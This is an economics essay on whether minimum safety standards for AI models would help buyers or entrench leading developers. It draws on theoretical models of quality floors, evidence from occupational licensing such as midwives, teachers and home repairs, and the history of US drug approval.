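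At a price of $2,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $2,000 will sell. Those cars are worth $1,000 on average to their owners and $1,500 to buyers, so buyers won't pay $2,000. If the price drops to $1,500, the owners of the best of these cars won't sell, and the rest are worth only $1,125 on average to buyers. At any price, the cars for sale are worth less to buyers than the price, so nobody sells a car.

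Now suppose inspectors ban the sale of cars worth less than $1,000. At a price of $3,000, all 60 remaining owners would be willing to sell. Their cars are worth $2,000 on average to them and $3,000 to buyers, so the sales go through and create $60,000 of value. The other 30 owners lose nothing, because they couldn't sell before either.

A stricter ban does worse. If inspectors bar every car worth less than $2,000, only 30 cars are sold, and the sales create $37,500 of value. But if buyers outnumber cars, they bid the price up to $3,750, and the owners of those 30 cars gain $37,500 between them instead of $15,000. Those owners would therefore prefer the stricter standard if they were writing it.

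Leland's general analysis of this trade-off found that quality tends to deteriorate whenever sellers know more than buyers, and that a minimum standard helps in some markets but is rarely the ideal solution. A standard is more likely to help if buyers care a lot about differences in quality, keep buying when prices rise and place little value on the worst products, and if good quality costs little to provide. He also found that an industry tends to set its own standard too high, as the owners of the best cars illustrate.

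AI meets these conditions only in part. Customers bought far more tokens as prices fell in 2026, so they respond strongly to price. Many choose the cheapest models, which suggests they value them. Nobody outside the companies knows what good safety work costs. These conditions apply to a standard that protects buyers, and one that protects third parties could be worthwhile without them.

Leland also accepted that certification would probably be better for everyone than licensing, according to a summary of his model on the blog Healthcare Economist. In the car example, an honest inspector who published each car's value would allow all 90 sales, including those of the cheapest cars. But a certificate doesn't protect pedestrians from a car with bad brakes.

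Metzger, in a working paper for the US Federal Trade Commission, agreed that hidden quality usually causes problems but denied that this alone justifies a standard. Leland's case assumes that the best sellers have the most to gain elsewhere, so they leave first when prices fall. If they have the least to gain elsewhere, the worst sellers may leave first, and a standard may be unnecessary. Metzger also considered rules that require an activity meant to improve quality, such as training, instead of quality itself, and these may or may not help. A safety floor that required testing without setting a level of safety would be such a rule.

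Hidden quality does more damage when buyers can't tell who made a product. McQuade, Salant and Winfree (2009), in *Markets with Untraceable Goods of Unknown Quality*, model sellers who share a reputation, as growers of Washington apples do. Suppose each point of average quality adds $1 to the price of an apple, and quality k costs a grower k²/2 dollars per apple. A grower selling alone chooses a quality of 1. If ten equal growers share the label, each gets a tenth of the benefit from improving its own apples and chooses a quality of 0.1. In the simplest version of the model, a quality of 1 is also best for society, and raising a minimum standard up to that level increases both sales and welfare.

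Most business customers know whose AI model they are buying, but people who use a model through another company's app often don't. McQuade and colleagues also find that if buyers know only a product's country of origin, a country that imposes a standard on its own exporters raises their profits and lowers those of unregulated foreign rivals. An American standard might therefore help American developers if customers came to see American models in general as safer. That benefit depends on customers caring about the kind of safety the law requires.

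### Two firms whose quality buyers can see

A standard can also help when buyers know exactly how good each product is. *Minimum Quality Standards, Fixed Costs, and Competition* (Ronnen, 1991) models such a market. If two firms sold identical products, they would undercut each other until neither earned anything, so one firm deliberately makes a much worse product and each serves different customers.

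A simple version of the model has three steps:

1. The leader chooses quality H and the rival chooses a lower quality L. Quality s costs a firm s²/2 once, and every copy it then sells costs nothing to make.
2. The firms set their prices.
3. Each buyer buys one item or none. A buyer with taste t gains t × quality − price. Taste is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

A buyer is indifferent between the two products when t equals the price difference divided by H − L, and indifferent between the cheap product and nothing when t equals the rival's price divided by L. These two points determine how much each firm sells. If each firm sets the best price it can given the other's, the leader charges 2H(H − L)/(4H − L) and sells to a share 2H/(4H − L) of all buyers. The rival charges L(H − L)/(4H − L) and sells to a share H/(4H − L). Multiplying price by sales gives their revenues:

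leader: 4H²(H − L)/(4H − L)²

rival: HL(H − L)/(4H − L)².

Both firms' revenues fall to zero as the rival's quality, L, approaches the leader's, H, so the firms choose different qualities. After the cost of quality, the leader's profit is highest at H = 0.2533 and the rival's at L = 0.0482, according to Chen and Serfes (2011), *Minimum quality standard regulation under imperfect quality observability*.

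A minimum standard above 0.0482 forces the rival to raise its quality, L. The leader then chooses the quality H that solves 4(4H² − 3HL + 2L²) = (4H − L)³. The values in the table are calculated from these formulas.

| | No floor | Floor of 0.08 | Floor of 0.096 | Floor of 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader's quality | 0.253 | 0.260 | 0.264 | 0.250 |
| Rival's quality | 0.048 | 0.080 | 0.096 | leaves |
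| Leader's price | 0.108 | 0.097 | 0.092 | 0.125 |
| Rival's price | 0.010 | 0.015 | 0.017 | none |
| Share of people who buy | 79% | 81% | 82.5% | 50% |
| Leader's profit | 0.0244 | 0.0190 | 0.0160 | 0.0313 |
| Rival's profit | 0.0015 | 0.0009 | 0.0000 | none |
| Buyers' combined gain | 0.043 | 0.053 | 0.058 | 0.031 |

With a floor of 0.08, the rival has to improve its product. The leader improves its own to keep the two products different, but only slightly, because quality is expensive. The quality gap narrows, so price competition intensifies. The leader's product gets better and cheaper. The rival's price rises by less than its quality does, so more people buy, and every buyer gains.

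The leader's profit falls by 22%. That profit is rent because buyers can see quality, so a moderate minimum standard both reduces the leader's rent and improves its product.

The rival's profit falls too. Ronnen found that a mild floor raises the weaker firm's profit, because it commits that firm to a better product than it would otherwise choose to make, but in this example the gain is tiny and has disappeared by a floor of 0.05.

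When the floor is just above 0.096, the rival can no longer cover the cost of the required quality and leaves the market. The leader, now a monopolist, lowers its quality to 0.250, raises its price by more than a third and nearly doubles its profit. Half of all potential buyers buy nothing, and buyers as a group are worse off than with no floor.

The leader may be able to force the rival out before the floor reaches that level. At a floor of 0.096, the rival just breaks even if the leader chooses a quality of 0.264. If the leader chooses 0.250 instead, the products are more alike and the rival makes a loss. Once the rival leaves, the leader earns 0.0313 instead of 0.0160. Lambertini and Scarpa (1999), in *Minimum Quality Standards and Predatory Behaviour*, find that a minimum standard can make this kind of predation possible.

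In this model the leader does best under a floor strict enough to remove its rival, second best with no floor, and worst under a moderate floor. A moderate floor also hurts the leader in Shapiro's market, so a leading company that supports one probably has a reason that the model omits. Lutz, Lyon and Maxwell, in *Strategic Quality Choice with Minimum Quality Standards*, likewise find that a standard raises quality and total welfare but cuts the industry's profits. A leader that can fix its quality before the regulator acts may do so to influence the standard.

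Unlike quality in Ronnen's model, AI safety is often invisible to buyers. Suppose a law makes each firm spend 0.002 on tests that no customer notices. The rival's profit of 0.0015 can't cover the cost, so it leaves the market. The leader pays for the tests, becomes the only seller and earns 0.0293, or 20% more than before the law. This is an extreme form of the effect Salop and Scheffman described. Real low-cost developers may have investors or a large home market to cover the tests, so the example overstates how easily a minimum standard would remove them.

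A regulator could also protect the weaker firm by capping the established firm's output instead of setting a general standard, as *Regulating quality by regulating quantity* recommends. The cap shields a newcomer from price competition, which makes investing in quality more profitable for the newcomer. A cap on the number of tokens a frontier developer can sell would have a similar effect, but customers would get less of the best model.

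### Different kinds of competition

In Ronnen's model, firms compete by cutting prices. In other markets, firms first decide how much to supply and then sell it for what the market will pay, as a hotel does when it builds a fixed number of rooms. Valletti (2000), in *Minimum Quality Standards under Cournot Competition*, finds that with this kind of competition a mild standard always lowers total welfare, the sum of buyers' gains and firms' profits. Buyers still gain, but less than firms lose, because fixed supplies prevent an all-out price war.

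The effect of a minimum standard also depends on the number of firms. Pezzino (2006), in *Minimum quality standards with more than two firms under Cournot competition*, works out four cases with the same buyers and costs as in the example. The table gives the effect, in thousandths, of a quality floor set 0.01 above the level the cheapest firm would choose without one.

| Market | Leader's quality | Buyers' gain | Firms' combined profit | Total welfare |
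|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms compete on price | +1.4 | +2.79 | −1.58 | +1.21 |
| Two firms compete on quantity | +0.4 | +1.03 | −1.36 | −0.33 |
| Three firms compete on price | −0.6 | +1.41 | −1.49 | −0.07 |
| Three firms compete on quantity | +0.1 | +0.48 | −0.76 | −0.28 |

Buyers gain in every case, but total welfare rises only when two firms compete on price. Carlo Scarpa's *Minimum Quality Standards with More Than Two Firms* (1998) covers the case of three firms competing on price. When the cheapest firm improves, the middle firm raises its own quality to stay ahead, which brings it closer to the leader. The leader then earns less from high quality and spends less on it, and average quality in the market falls. Pezzino calls this a serious "perverse" effect for products such as fire alarms, where the regulator wants better quality more than lower prices.

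AI has features of both kinds of competition. The price cuts of summer 2026 look like Ronnen's model, but developers also reserve computing power years in advance, and a developer that has run out of chips can't serve more customers by charging less. The industry also has many more than two sellers. Ronnen's gain for society as a whole may therefore not carry over to AI, although the gain for buyers probably would if the floor drove no developers out of the market.

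Pezzino's totals count every firm's profit, but a government may care only about domestic firms. Under price competition among three firms, the small loss of 0.07 becomes a gain of 1.08 if the leader is foreign, because the leader's lost profit no longer counts. If only the cheapest firm is foreign, the small loss remains. By this reasoning, a country that buys its best AI models from abroad has more to gain from a floor than the United States, which is home to the leading sellers and buys cheap models from China.

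A standard can also be disguised protectionism. *Minimum Quality Standards and Equilibrium Selection with Asymmetric Firms* (Bonroy and Constantatos, 2005) studies a domestic firm that faces a more efficient foreign one. Without a standard, the foreign firm would normally make the better product. A high enough standard can lead the domestic firm to make it instead, which raises that firm's profit but lowers world welfare. Outsiders can't easily detect the protection because the rule applies equally to both firms.

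The effect of a standard also depends on whether quality adds a one-off cost or a cost per item. Claude Crampes and Abraham Hollander, in *Duopoly and Quality Standards* (1995), assume that quality raises the cost of every item, as better ingredients do for a baker. For an AI developer, testing before release is a one-off cost, like the cost in Ronnen's model, while a filter that checks every request uses computing power each time. A rule that required the filter would raise the rival's cost per token, and the rival would pass some of that on to its customers. In Crampes and Hollander's model, a mild standard still raises both firms' quality and total welfare. But according to Ecchia and Lambertini's summary, all buyers gain only if the quality gap narrows enough for fiercer competition to outweigh the higher cost.

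A firm with a lower-quality product can earn more than its higher-quality rival. *Minimum quality standards and market dominance in vertically differentiated duopoly* (Kuhn, 2007) models a market in which every product gives buyers some basic benefit, whatever its quality. As that benefit grows relative to what buyers will pay for quality, the lower-quality firm overtakes its rival first in market share and then in profit. If most customers want only a competent assistant for routine work, a low-cost AI developer might become the stronger company and find a minimum safety standard easier to afford than the frontier developer does.

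Buyers may also prefer one brand for reasons unrelated to quality, as some programmers prefer the style of one model's answers. *The Effects of Minimum Quality Standards* (Garella, 2003) adds such preferences to a market with two firms. With one choice of values, improving quality costs the weaker firm twice as much as the stronger one, and a floor that raises the weaker firm's quality from 0.156 to 0.25 lowers the leader's from 0.356 to 0.344. The leader loses customers to the improved product, so it has fewer sales over which to spread its spending on quality. For some values, average quality falls and buyers are worse off overall.

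Garella also describes how a floor could help newcomers. Buyers may fear that an unknown firm's product is dangerously bad. A floor rules out the worst cases, so buyers expect better quality from the newcomer and are more willing to buy from it. This works even if the floor is lower than the quality of every product already on sale. An unfamiliar AI developer might gain customers this way if buyers trusted the regulator to enforce the rule.

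### Floors that firms can miss

In the examples so far, every firm obeys the standard or leaves the market. But Chen and Serfes (2011) report that a third of California's nursing homes still failed to meet minimum staffing rules three years after they took effect, and that about 20% of child care centres broke rules such as those on group size.

In their model, an inspector measures each firm's quality with random error and fines it in proportion to how far the measurement falls below the floor. Buyers see the true quality. With a low fine, a floor of 0.22 raises the rival's quality only from 0.048 to 0.050. The rival prefers paying fines to meeting the floor, and its profit falls from 0.0015 to 0.0012.

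Raising the floor can then widen the quality gap between the leader and its rival. At a floor of 0.23, the leader's quality of 0.254 is close enough to the floor that a measurement error could lead to a fine, so it improves its product to be safe. The rival is so far below the floor that a slightly better product would hardly change its chance of a fine. The leader therefore improves more, price competition weakens, and prices rise relative to quality. Some people stop buying. When the floor is below about 0.218, raising it has the opposite effect, and every buyer gains. In this example, the changes are very small.

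Chen and Serfes find that a heavier fine can narrow the gap in cases where a stricter floor would widen it. Better measurement can lead a firm that already meets the standard to lower its quality, because the firm keeps some extra quality as protection against an inspector's mistakes and needs less of it when mistakes are rarer. This is a concern for AI because testers may get different results from the same model on different days. A demanding floor with weak penalties could lead careful developers to test more while changing little at careless ones.

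### Floors and future profits

A standard can also weaken a firm's reasons to be careful about anything it doesn't cover. Thomas Hellmann, Kevin Murdock and Joseph Stiglitz made this argument about banks in *Liberalization, Moral Hazard in Banking, and Prudential Regulation* (2000). Regulators require banks to hold a minimum amount of their owners' money, called capital, so that the owners lose money if the bank fails.

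In the earlier example, the bank's licence was worth 10 in future profits, and its owners declined an even-odds gamble with an average gain of 4 and an average loss of 5. If a regulator now makes them put in 2 of their own money and the licence keeps its value, the average loss rises to 6 and gambling becomes even less attractive.

But capital costs the bank more than deposits do every year, and this reduces the value of the licence. If that value falls to 5, the owners have only 7 to lose, or 3.5 on average, and they take the gamble. In this example, the requirement makes the bank safer only if the licence is still worth more than 6 afterwards. Hellmann and colleagues therefore recommend combining capital requirements with a limit on the interest banks may pay depositors, which restrains competition and keeps licences valuable.

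A safety floor could have the same side effect. The yearly cost of audits and tests lowers a developer's expected profit, so it has less to lose from a disaster. It might then take more risks in areas that the floor doesn't cover, such as giving a model more freedom inside the developer's own computer systems. This doesn't happen in Shapiro's model, because the floor there reduces what a firm can save by cheating, whereas the new rule doesn't reduce what the bank can gain by gambling. The danger is therefore greatest when a floor is expensive and covers only a small part of what could go wrong.

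### Developers and the companies that build on them

Two companies are often responsible for the safety of one AI product. A developer trains a general model, and an application builder adapts it for a purpose such as screening patients. In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) ask which of the two a minimum standard should cover.

In the simplest version of their game, the two companies agree how to share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the final product. The developer then raises safety to some level, at a cost equal to the square of that level. The builder raises it further, at a cost equal to the square of the increase. Suppose they split the revenue equally and each unit of safety adds 1 to revenue. Without a floor, the developer stops at 0.25 and the builder raises safety to 0.5. Each earns 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.25², or 0.1875.

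| Rule | Developer's safety level | Final safety level | Developer's profit | Builder's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No floor | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Builder must reach 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.125 | 0.3125 |
| Developer must reach 0.50 and builder 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

A floor of 0.40 on the builder alone makes the product less safe, even though the product already reaches 0.50 without it. The developer knows that the builder must deliver 0.40 whatever happens, so it stops spending on safety and leaves the builder to do all the safety work for a small profit. In this example, every floor on the builder between 0.375 and 0.50 reduces safety. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with quadratic costs like these, some weak floor on the builder will reduce safety whenever both companies receive part of the revenue.

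In the example, a minimum standard for both companies doubles safety and raises both their profits. Each would do more if it could trust the other to do the same, but without a law, the builder has an incentive to cut back once the developer has paid for its share. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may be why some companies ask for regulation. Their explanation is similar to the argument that a minimum standard frees developers from a race, except that here the companies are partners instead of rivals.

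The model applies best to safety that customers pay for, such as correct medical advice, because revenue in the model rises with safety. It leaves out harm to outsiders. It also has only one developer, so the builder can't switch to a more careful one. Its results are still evidence against a law that regulates uses of AI lightly and ignores the underlying models.

Competition among builders can also affect quality. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) models two builders that pay a developer to adapt its model with their own data. Policies that push down the builders' prices can leave too little return on that work, so the builders do less of it and their products get worse. Such policies help consumers only if computing or data preparation is expensive. Policies that strengthen competition on quality, such as stopping misleading claims, always help consumers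 in the model, although they lower the builders' profits. The paper doesn't study a minimum standard, but its results support making quality easier to compare when buyers are the people at risk.

Safety demands can make it easier to enter the market. *Safety vs. Performance* (2024), by Meena Jagadeesan, Michael Jordan and Jacob Steinhardt, considers a well-known developer that gives up some performance to make its model safer, because misbehavior could damage its reputation. A newcomer attracts less attention and can give up less. Suppose the established developer has trained its model on 100 units of data, and its safety measures reduce performance as much as losing 60 units would. The newcomer can match it with little more than 40 units. The paper analyzes a simple statistical model instead of a language model, so the numbers for real developers could be very different.

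A minimum standard that applied equally to both companies would remove this advantage. The newcomer would need 100 units of data to match the established developer, which would fully restore the barrier to entry. A standard that covered only large developers would preserve the newcomer's advantage, but part of that advantage comes from selling a less safe model.

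## What occupational licensing has done to quality and competition

In economic models, a minimum standard can help every buyer or let the strongest seller take over the market, so we need evidence from markets where governments have imposed one. The largest body of evidence comes from occupational licensing. About one in five employed American adults holds a government licence to do their job, and states differ in which jobs they license. Minnesota licenses dental assistants, for example, and neighbouring Wisconsin does not. These differences let economists compare similar workers under different rules.

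A licence goes further than a minimum safety standard, but most licences include a minimum standard, so studies of licensing give some idea of what such a standard can achieve.

### Fewer workers and higher prices

Kleiner and Soltas (2022), in *A Welfare Analysis of Occupational Licensing in U.S. States*, used survey data to test whether pay and employment differ where the share of workers with a licence is unusually high for both the occupation and the state. They found that moving an occupation from entirely unlicensed to entirely licensed raises hourly wages by 15% and hours per worker by 3%, and cuts employment by 29%.

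Suppose 100 people each work 40 hours a week at $20 an hour, so customers spend $80,000 a week. By these figures, after licensing 71 people work 41.2 hours at $23, and customers spend about $67,000. If the licence had made the work much more valuable, customers would have kept buying despite the higher price. In Kleiner and Soltas's model, the fall in spending therefore means that customers lose, and the fall in employment means that workers lose.

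For every $10 that licensing adds to the price, customers value the work about $8 more, so they lose only a little. Workers lose more, because higher wages cover only about 60% of the cost of the extra training. Licensing reduces the total value that an occupation creates for workers and customers by about 12%, and workers bear 70% of that loss. Existing workers often avoid the loss because many laws exempt them from the new training, which helps explain why they support licensing.

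These estimates cover only occupations that some states license and others don't. Kleiner and Soltas found that customers value licensing more in occupations that more states license. Extending that trend, they estimate that a licence adds 0% to what customers will pay in an occupation that no state licenses and 50% in one that every state licenses, such as medicine. That would make licensing doctors worthwhile, but nobody can check the estimate directly because every state licenses doctors.

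Evans and Guinnane (2005) point out in *Reputational Externality and Self-Regulation* that incomes would rise if licensing restricted competition, but also if it made customers more willing to trust the service. Higher pay alone therefore doesn't show that a licence restricts competition.

Customers also find it harder to hire someone where a licence is required. Marginal Revolution's *Does Angi Recommend Occupational Licensing?* (2023) summarises a study of Angi, a website that passes homeowners' requests to contractors. Contractors accepted roughly 46% of requests where the task required a licence and 59% in similar places where it didn't, a drop of 12.3 percentage points, or 21%. Demand did not rise, so the cause was a shortage of contractors. After New Jersey began to license pool contractors, it became harder to find one there than in other states.

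### Home repairs, where customers rely on reviews

If licences improved home repairs, customers should be more satisfied where the rules are stricter. Farronato, Fradkin and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, using more than a million requests for work such as painting and interior design on another home-services website. Professionals send quotes, and the customer sees each one's price, reviews and, if the website has verified a licence, a badge showing it.

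The website took a median of six days to verify a licence, so a professional had the same skills and licence just before and just after the verification badge appeared, and only the customer's information changed. The badge made no statistically significant difference to the chance of being hired, but a professional's first review raised it immediately.

In a separate national survey of people who had recently paid for home improvements, fewer than 1% gave licensing as one of their top three reasons for choosing a contractor. Only 61% were sure the person they hired had a licence, and most of those found out when they signed the contract. Some customers may have ignored licences because they assumed all contractors had one.

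Farronato and colleagues also compared states with stricter and looser rules for the same work. Where rules were stricter, customers got fewer quotes and higher prices, but they gave no better ratings and were no more likely to use the website again. The 2024 version of the study adds some evidence that customers treat reviews and licences as substitutes.

Ratings are a poor measure of safety, though. A customer may give an electrician five stars for faulty wiring that starts a fire years later. Farronato and colleagues acknowledge that their data may miss hidden defects, harm to people other than the customer, and very rare disasters, which are the main concerns about AI.

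### Teachers, and why a test can fail

Licensing tests can raise pay without attracting better-qualified workers. In *Does teacher testing raise teacher quality?*, Angrist and Guryan (2007) studied American states that began to require tests of new teachers, using national surveys between 1987 and 2000 that each covered nearly 5,000 school districts. Requiring a basic skills test raised the pay of teachers with a bachelor's degree by 2.4%, or by 3.4% after allowing for existing trends in each state. But new teachers did not come from more selective colleges and were no more likely to teach a subject they had studied. A smaller share of them were Hispanic.

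Angrist and Guryan's theory explains how this can happen. Suppose a school pays $50,000, and what people could earn in other jobs reflects their ability and is spread evenly upwards from $20,000. Everyone who could earn less than $50,000 elsewhere applies, so the average applicant could earn $35,000. A free and perfect test that excludes anyone below $30,000 raises the average to $40,000. Now suppose that preparing for the test costs $12,000 in time and fees. The strongest applicants, who could earn more than $38,000 elsewhere, no longer apply, and the average falls to $34,000 even though the test still excludes the weakest. Real tests also fail some good teachers and pass some bad ones.

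An average can therefore hide an improvement among the worst teachers. Larsen, Ju and colleagues (2020), in *The Effect of Occupational Licensing Stringency on the Teacher Quality Distribution*, studied both ends of the quality range. They combined 37 kinds of state requirement from 1991 to 2007 into a single measure of strictness, which mostly reflects required academic courses. They judged teachers by the selectivity of their colleges.

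When the measure of strictness rose by one standard deviation (a typical difference between states and years), secondary teachers at the tenth percentile improved by 0.14 standard deviations. The average rose slightly and the ninetieth percentile fell slightly, but neither change was statistically significant. Larsen and colleagues found no effect on elementary teachers and no clear sign that poor districts lost good teachers. Other requirements, including tests, had no consistent effect, which is consistent with Angrist and Guryan's findings.

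A safety floor is also meant to improve the worst suppliers, so researchers who looked only at average safety could miss its main benefit. But the quality of a teacher's college is only an indirect measure of teaching, and neither study shows that pupils learned more.

### Midwives, where licensing saved lives

Around 1900, midwives, usually without formal training, attended about half of American births. Most states had no rules on who could practise. Between 1900 and 1940, 22 states and at least a dozen towns and cities began to require a licence, at different times. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson, Brown and colleagues, 2020) compares the change in deaths in childbirth after each law with the change in states that had not altered their rules.

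Licensing midwives reduced maternal deaths by 7% to 8%, or about 44 for every 100,000 births. One estimate suggests that midwives attended 40% of births in the years before the First World War. If that is right, and the laws helped only midwives' patients, deaths among those patients fell by about 18%.

Other changes, such as better hygiene, could have reduced deaths at the same time, so Anderson and colleagues checked causes of death that midwives could not affect. Deaths from tetanus, and from blood infections unrelated to childbirth, did not fall when the licensing laws took effect. Maternal deaths also had not begun to fall faster in the states that passed the laws before they took effect. In a separate analysis of towns and cities, licensing reduced maternal deaths by 6.7%.

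The requirements for midwives were often modest. Mississippi judged applicants on character, cleanliness, intelligence and whether they had a reputation for calling a doctor in difficult cases. Deaths fell by about 5% in states where basic instruction from a nurse or health officer was enough, and by about 13% where midwives had to graduate from a recognised school, though the difference between the two could be due to chance. Much of the teaching covered clean hands, when to call a doctor and what not to do.

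Enforcement seems to have mattered too. Deaths fell by about 9% in towns of more than 10,000 people, where officials were reportedly stricter. They fell by about 4% elsewhere, a drop too small to distinguish from no effect.

Anderson and colleagues found no sign that licensing reduced the number of professional midwives. Licensing may even have increased the number, from about 74 to 86 per 100,000 women of childbearing age, although that estimate is uncertain. They had no count of untrained women who helped neighbours give birth, so the total supply of help may still have fallen.

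The politics behind these laws seem to fit the theory of regulatory capture. Doctors had a commercial interest in the rules because they competed with midwives. They campaigned against midwives, and some wanted to abolish the occupation. Yet studies from the time found that mothers attended by doctors died more often than mothers attended by trained midwives. The doctors' account of the danger midwives posed was at best one-sided, but the rules still saved lives.

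### Child care, where better quality meant fewer places

Some rules apply to a business rather than a person, such as the minimum staff-to-child ratios and education requirements for directors that American states set for child care centres. Hotz and Xiao (2011), in *The Impact of Regulations on the Supply and Quality of Care*, followed individual centres and local markets as these rules changed. Regulation raised the quality of care, especially in richer areas, and reduced the number of centres, especially in poorer ones.

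*The Impact of Minimum Quality Standards on Firm Entry* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006), an early version of the research, combined census data on businesses with records of which childcare centres had earned voluntary accreditation. It found that stricter staffing rules deterred new centres from opening.

The quality figures cover only childcare centres that are still open. If a staffing rule closes the two worst of a town's ten centres, average quality rises even if the other eight change nothing. If the families who lost their places turn to an unregulated neighbour, their children may be worse off, but the figures would not include those children.

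### Where licensing improved quality

| Rule | Situation before | Effect on quality | Effect on supply or price |
|---|---|---|---|
| First licences for midwives, 1900–1940 | Few or no rules, little training | 7–8% fewer maternal deaths | No sign of fewer professional midwives |
| Stricter licences for home repairs | Some rules, online reviews | No better ratings | Fewer quotes, higher prices |
| Tests for teachers | College degree already usual | No gain found | Pay up 2.4–3.4% |
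| More required courses for teachers | College degree already usual | Weakest secondary teachers improved | No clear loss in poor districts |
| Staffing and education rules for child care | Rules varied by state | Higher, mostly in richer areas | Fewer centres, mostly in poorer areas |

The table suggests that licensing helps most when suppliers are poorly trained, mistakes do severe harm and customers can't judge the work. Early midwifery meets all three conditions. A mother could not tell whether her midwife carried an infection, and many women trusted doctors who were more dangerous than midwives. Home repairs mostly do not meet them, since customers can see for themselves when a wall is badly painted.

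Dentistry shows that the first condition is important. Kleiner and Kudrle (2000) examined the teeth of US Air Force recruits and found that those who had grown up in states with stricter licensing rules had no better dental health than the others, although basic treatment cost more in those states. Stricter rules might have been expected to help because patients can't easily judge a filling, but all the recruits had grown up where dentists already needed a licence. The same seems true of nurse-midwives today. Anderson and colleagues cite 2017 research in which requiring a doctor to supervise them led to more caesareans without improving babies' health. Adding requirements to a trained profession seems to achieve much less than setting the first ones.

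Electricians fit the pattern less well. Farronato and colleagues list them among the occupations where stricter licensing did not improve quality, even though bad wiring is dangerous and hard to see. One possible reason is that people who can't find or afford an electrician do the wiring themselves. Even where bad work does severe, hidden harm, a rule can fail if it drives customers to something worse.

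Teaching is a different kind of exception. Required courses improved the weakest teachers, even though schools can interview applicants and poor teachers rarely put anyone in physical danger. But the gain was small and hard to compare with preventing a death.

A licence can also increase supply by giving more people a legal way into a market, whereas the early laws restricted markets that were open to anyone. Kiser studied births from 1989 to 2021 in states that began to license midwives who are not nurses. Home births rose by 20% to 30%, and Kiser found little evidence of any effect on the health of mothers or babies.

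Midwifery also had known methods of preventing infection that worked and were cheap to teach. Officials had to make midwives follow them, and a licence was only one way to do that. North Carolina did not license midwives until 1935, but it had set a minimum safety standard years earlier by requiring them to wash their hands before touching a patient. Anderson and colleagues did not measure this rule's effect separately, so their results can't show how much of the gain came from better practice and how much from the power to exclude people.

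Many more studies have found no benefit to quality from licensing than have found one. The Institute for Justice's *Appendix C* lists earlier research, much of which found no effect on quality or a negative one. The institute campaigns against licensing, but Farronato and colleagues also describe findings of better quality as rare. Many of these studies rely on customer ratings, such as Tripadvisor scores for tour guides, and nearly all measure the effect of stricter rules in a market that already had some.

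### What carries over to AI

A midwife's licence certifies a person, who then works unsupervised at each birth, whereas an AI licence would probably certify a model. Every copy of a model is the same until someone changes it, so one good test can reveal more about its later behaviour than an exam can about a midwife's. But developers release new versions every few weeks, and a test of one version may not hold for the next. Certifying the developer's methods, such as how it tests and when it delays a release, would be closer to licensing a midwife.

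Kleiner and Soltas estimate that much of the loss from occupational licensing comes from the time each worker spends in training. An AI developer, by contrast, pays for a test once, however many customers it has.

Losing some AI developers would not necessarily cause a shortage, as losing plumbers might, but it could harm competition more. A state that lost 29% of its plumbers would still have thousands competing for work, but losing two of seven comparable AI developers would make it much easier for the other five to raise prices. If a law exempted models already on sale, as some midwifery laws exempted women already practising, established developers would gain the same advantage that existing workers often get from licensing.

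Licensing studies mostly measure harm to customers. Kleiner and Soltas assume that an occupation does no harm to outsiders, and they warn that construction work, which can injure passers-by, may justify a licence that customers would not pay for. Their estimated loss of 12% therefore doesn't apply to an AI rule meant to protect the public from cyberattacks or biological weapons. The finding that customers ignore licence badges doesn't count against such a rule either, since the rule isn't meant to benefit customers.

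Of these cases, only midwifery affected something close to an outsider, the newborn, who did not choose the midwife. Licensing reduced infant deaths by about 3% overall and by nearly 10% among non-white babies, whose mothers relied on midwives more. Anderson and colleagues consider these results less certain than their results for mothers, because cities and states were also improving milk and encouraging breastfeeding. But parents care about their babies, so newborns had a protection that the victims of an AI-assisted attack would lack.

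Some supporters of AI rules also worry that one careless company could damage the whole industry's reputation. Evans and Guinnane describe a similar fear among small member-owned banks in nineteenth-century Germany. One group of these banks campaigned for compulsory audits, arguing that failures in a rival group made the public distrust them all. An 1889 law required an audit every two years, but each group kept complaining that the other's standards were too low. In Evans and Guinnane's model, a common regulator can create a shared reputation only if the groups face fairly similar costs of good quality. Otherwise the regulator is tempted to enforce a lower standard on the group that finds quality expensive, and customers expect this. Low-cost AI developers, which have less money for testing, might be such a group.

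### Is AI more like midwifery or home repairs?

The best evidence on whether a minimum standard would help is how the worst current models perform. Outside testers could buy access to every widely used model and run the same basic checks, such as whether the model helps a user plan an attack on a hospital's computers. If several popular models failed checks that others passed at low cost, AI would resemble midwifery before licensing. If nearly all passed, a minimum standard would be more like stricter requirements for dentists, and would probably raise costs for little gain.

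Researchers also need to know whether any AI safeguard prevents harm the way handwashing prevents infection. They could give the same model to two groups of testers, one with a proposed safeguard and one without, and count how many in each group complete a dangerous task. If the safeguard makes no difference, requiring it would raise costs without making the model safer.

The website experiment would be easy to copy. A company that sells access to many models could add a badge to each one that passes an independent safety test, after a short, random delay, and see whether customers switch to the models with badges. If they did, certification might be enough to address errors that harm customers, though not dangers to outsiders.

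Once a law is in force, economists could compare developers it covers with slightly smaller ones it exempts. They would have to compare results on hidden safety tests, because serious accidents are too rare. They should also track results that the law could not have affected, as Anderson and colleagues did with tetanus, in case every developer was improving anyway. And they would need to count customers who moved to models outside the law, since the older studies miss people who turned to untrained birth attendants or unregulated child care. The law would resemble the midwifery laws if failing models improved and customers stayed, or home-repair licensing if prices rose and developers left while test results stayed the same.

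## Drug approval and cheap generics

In the United States, a company needs official approval to sell a new medicine. When ten or more companies make copies of the same medicine, its price typically falls to about 1% of the original's. Strict standards can therefore coexist with low-cost rivals in medicine, as supporters of minimum safety standards hope they will in AI. American law took almost fifty years to combine strict drug approval with cheap copies.

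### Safety in 1938, effectiveness in 1962

In 1937 the company S.E. Massengill began selling a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a common treatment for strep throat. Its laboratory checked the flavour, appearance and smell, but nobody checked whether the liquid was poisonous. It contained diethylene glycol, a toxic chemical used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for AI regulation, opens with this case.

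Congress responded in 1938 with the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which required companies to send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) evidence that a new drug was safe. *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation* (Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas, 1978) explains that approval was automatic if the agency did not reject the drug within 60 days.

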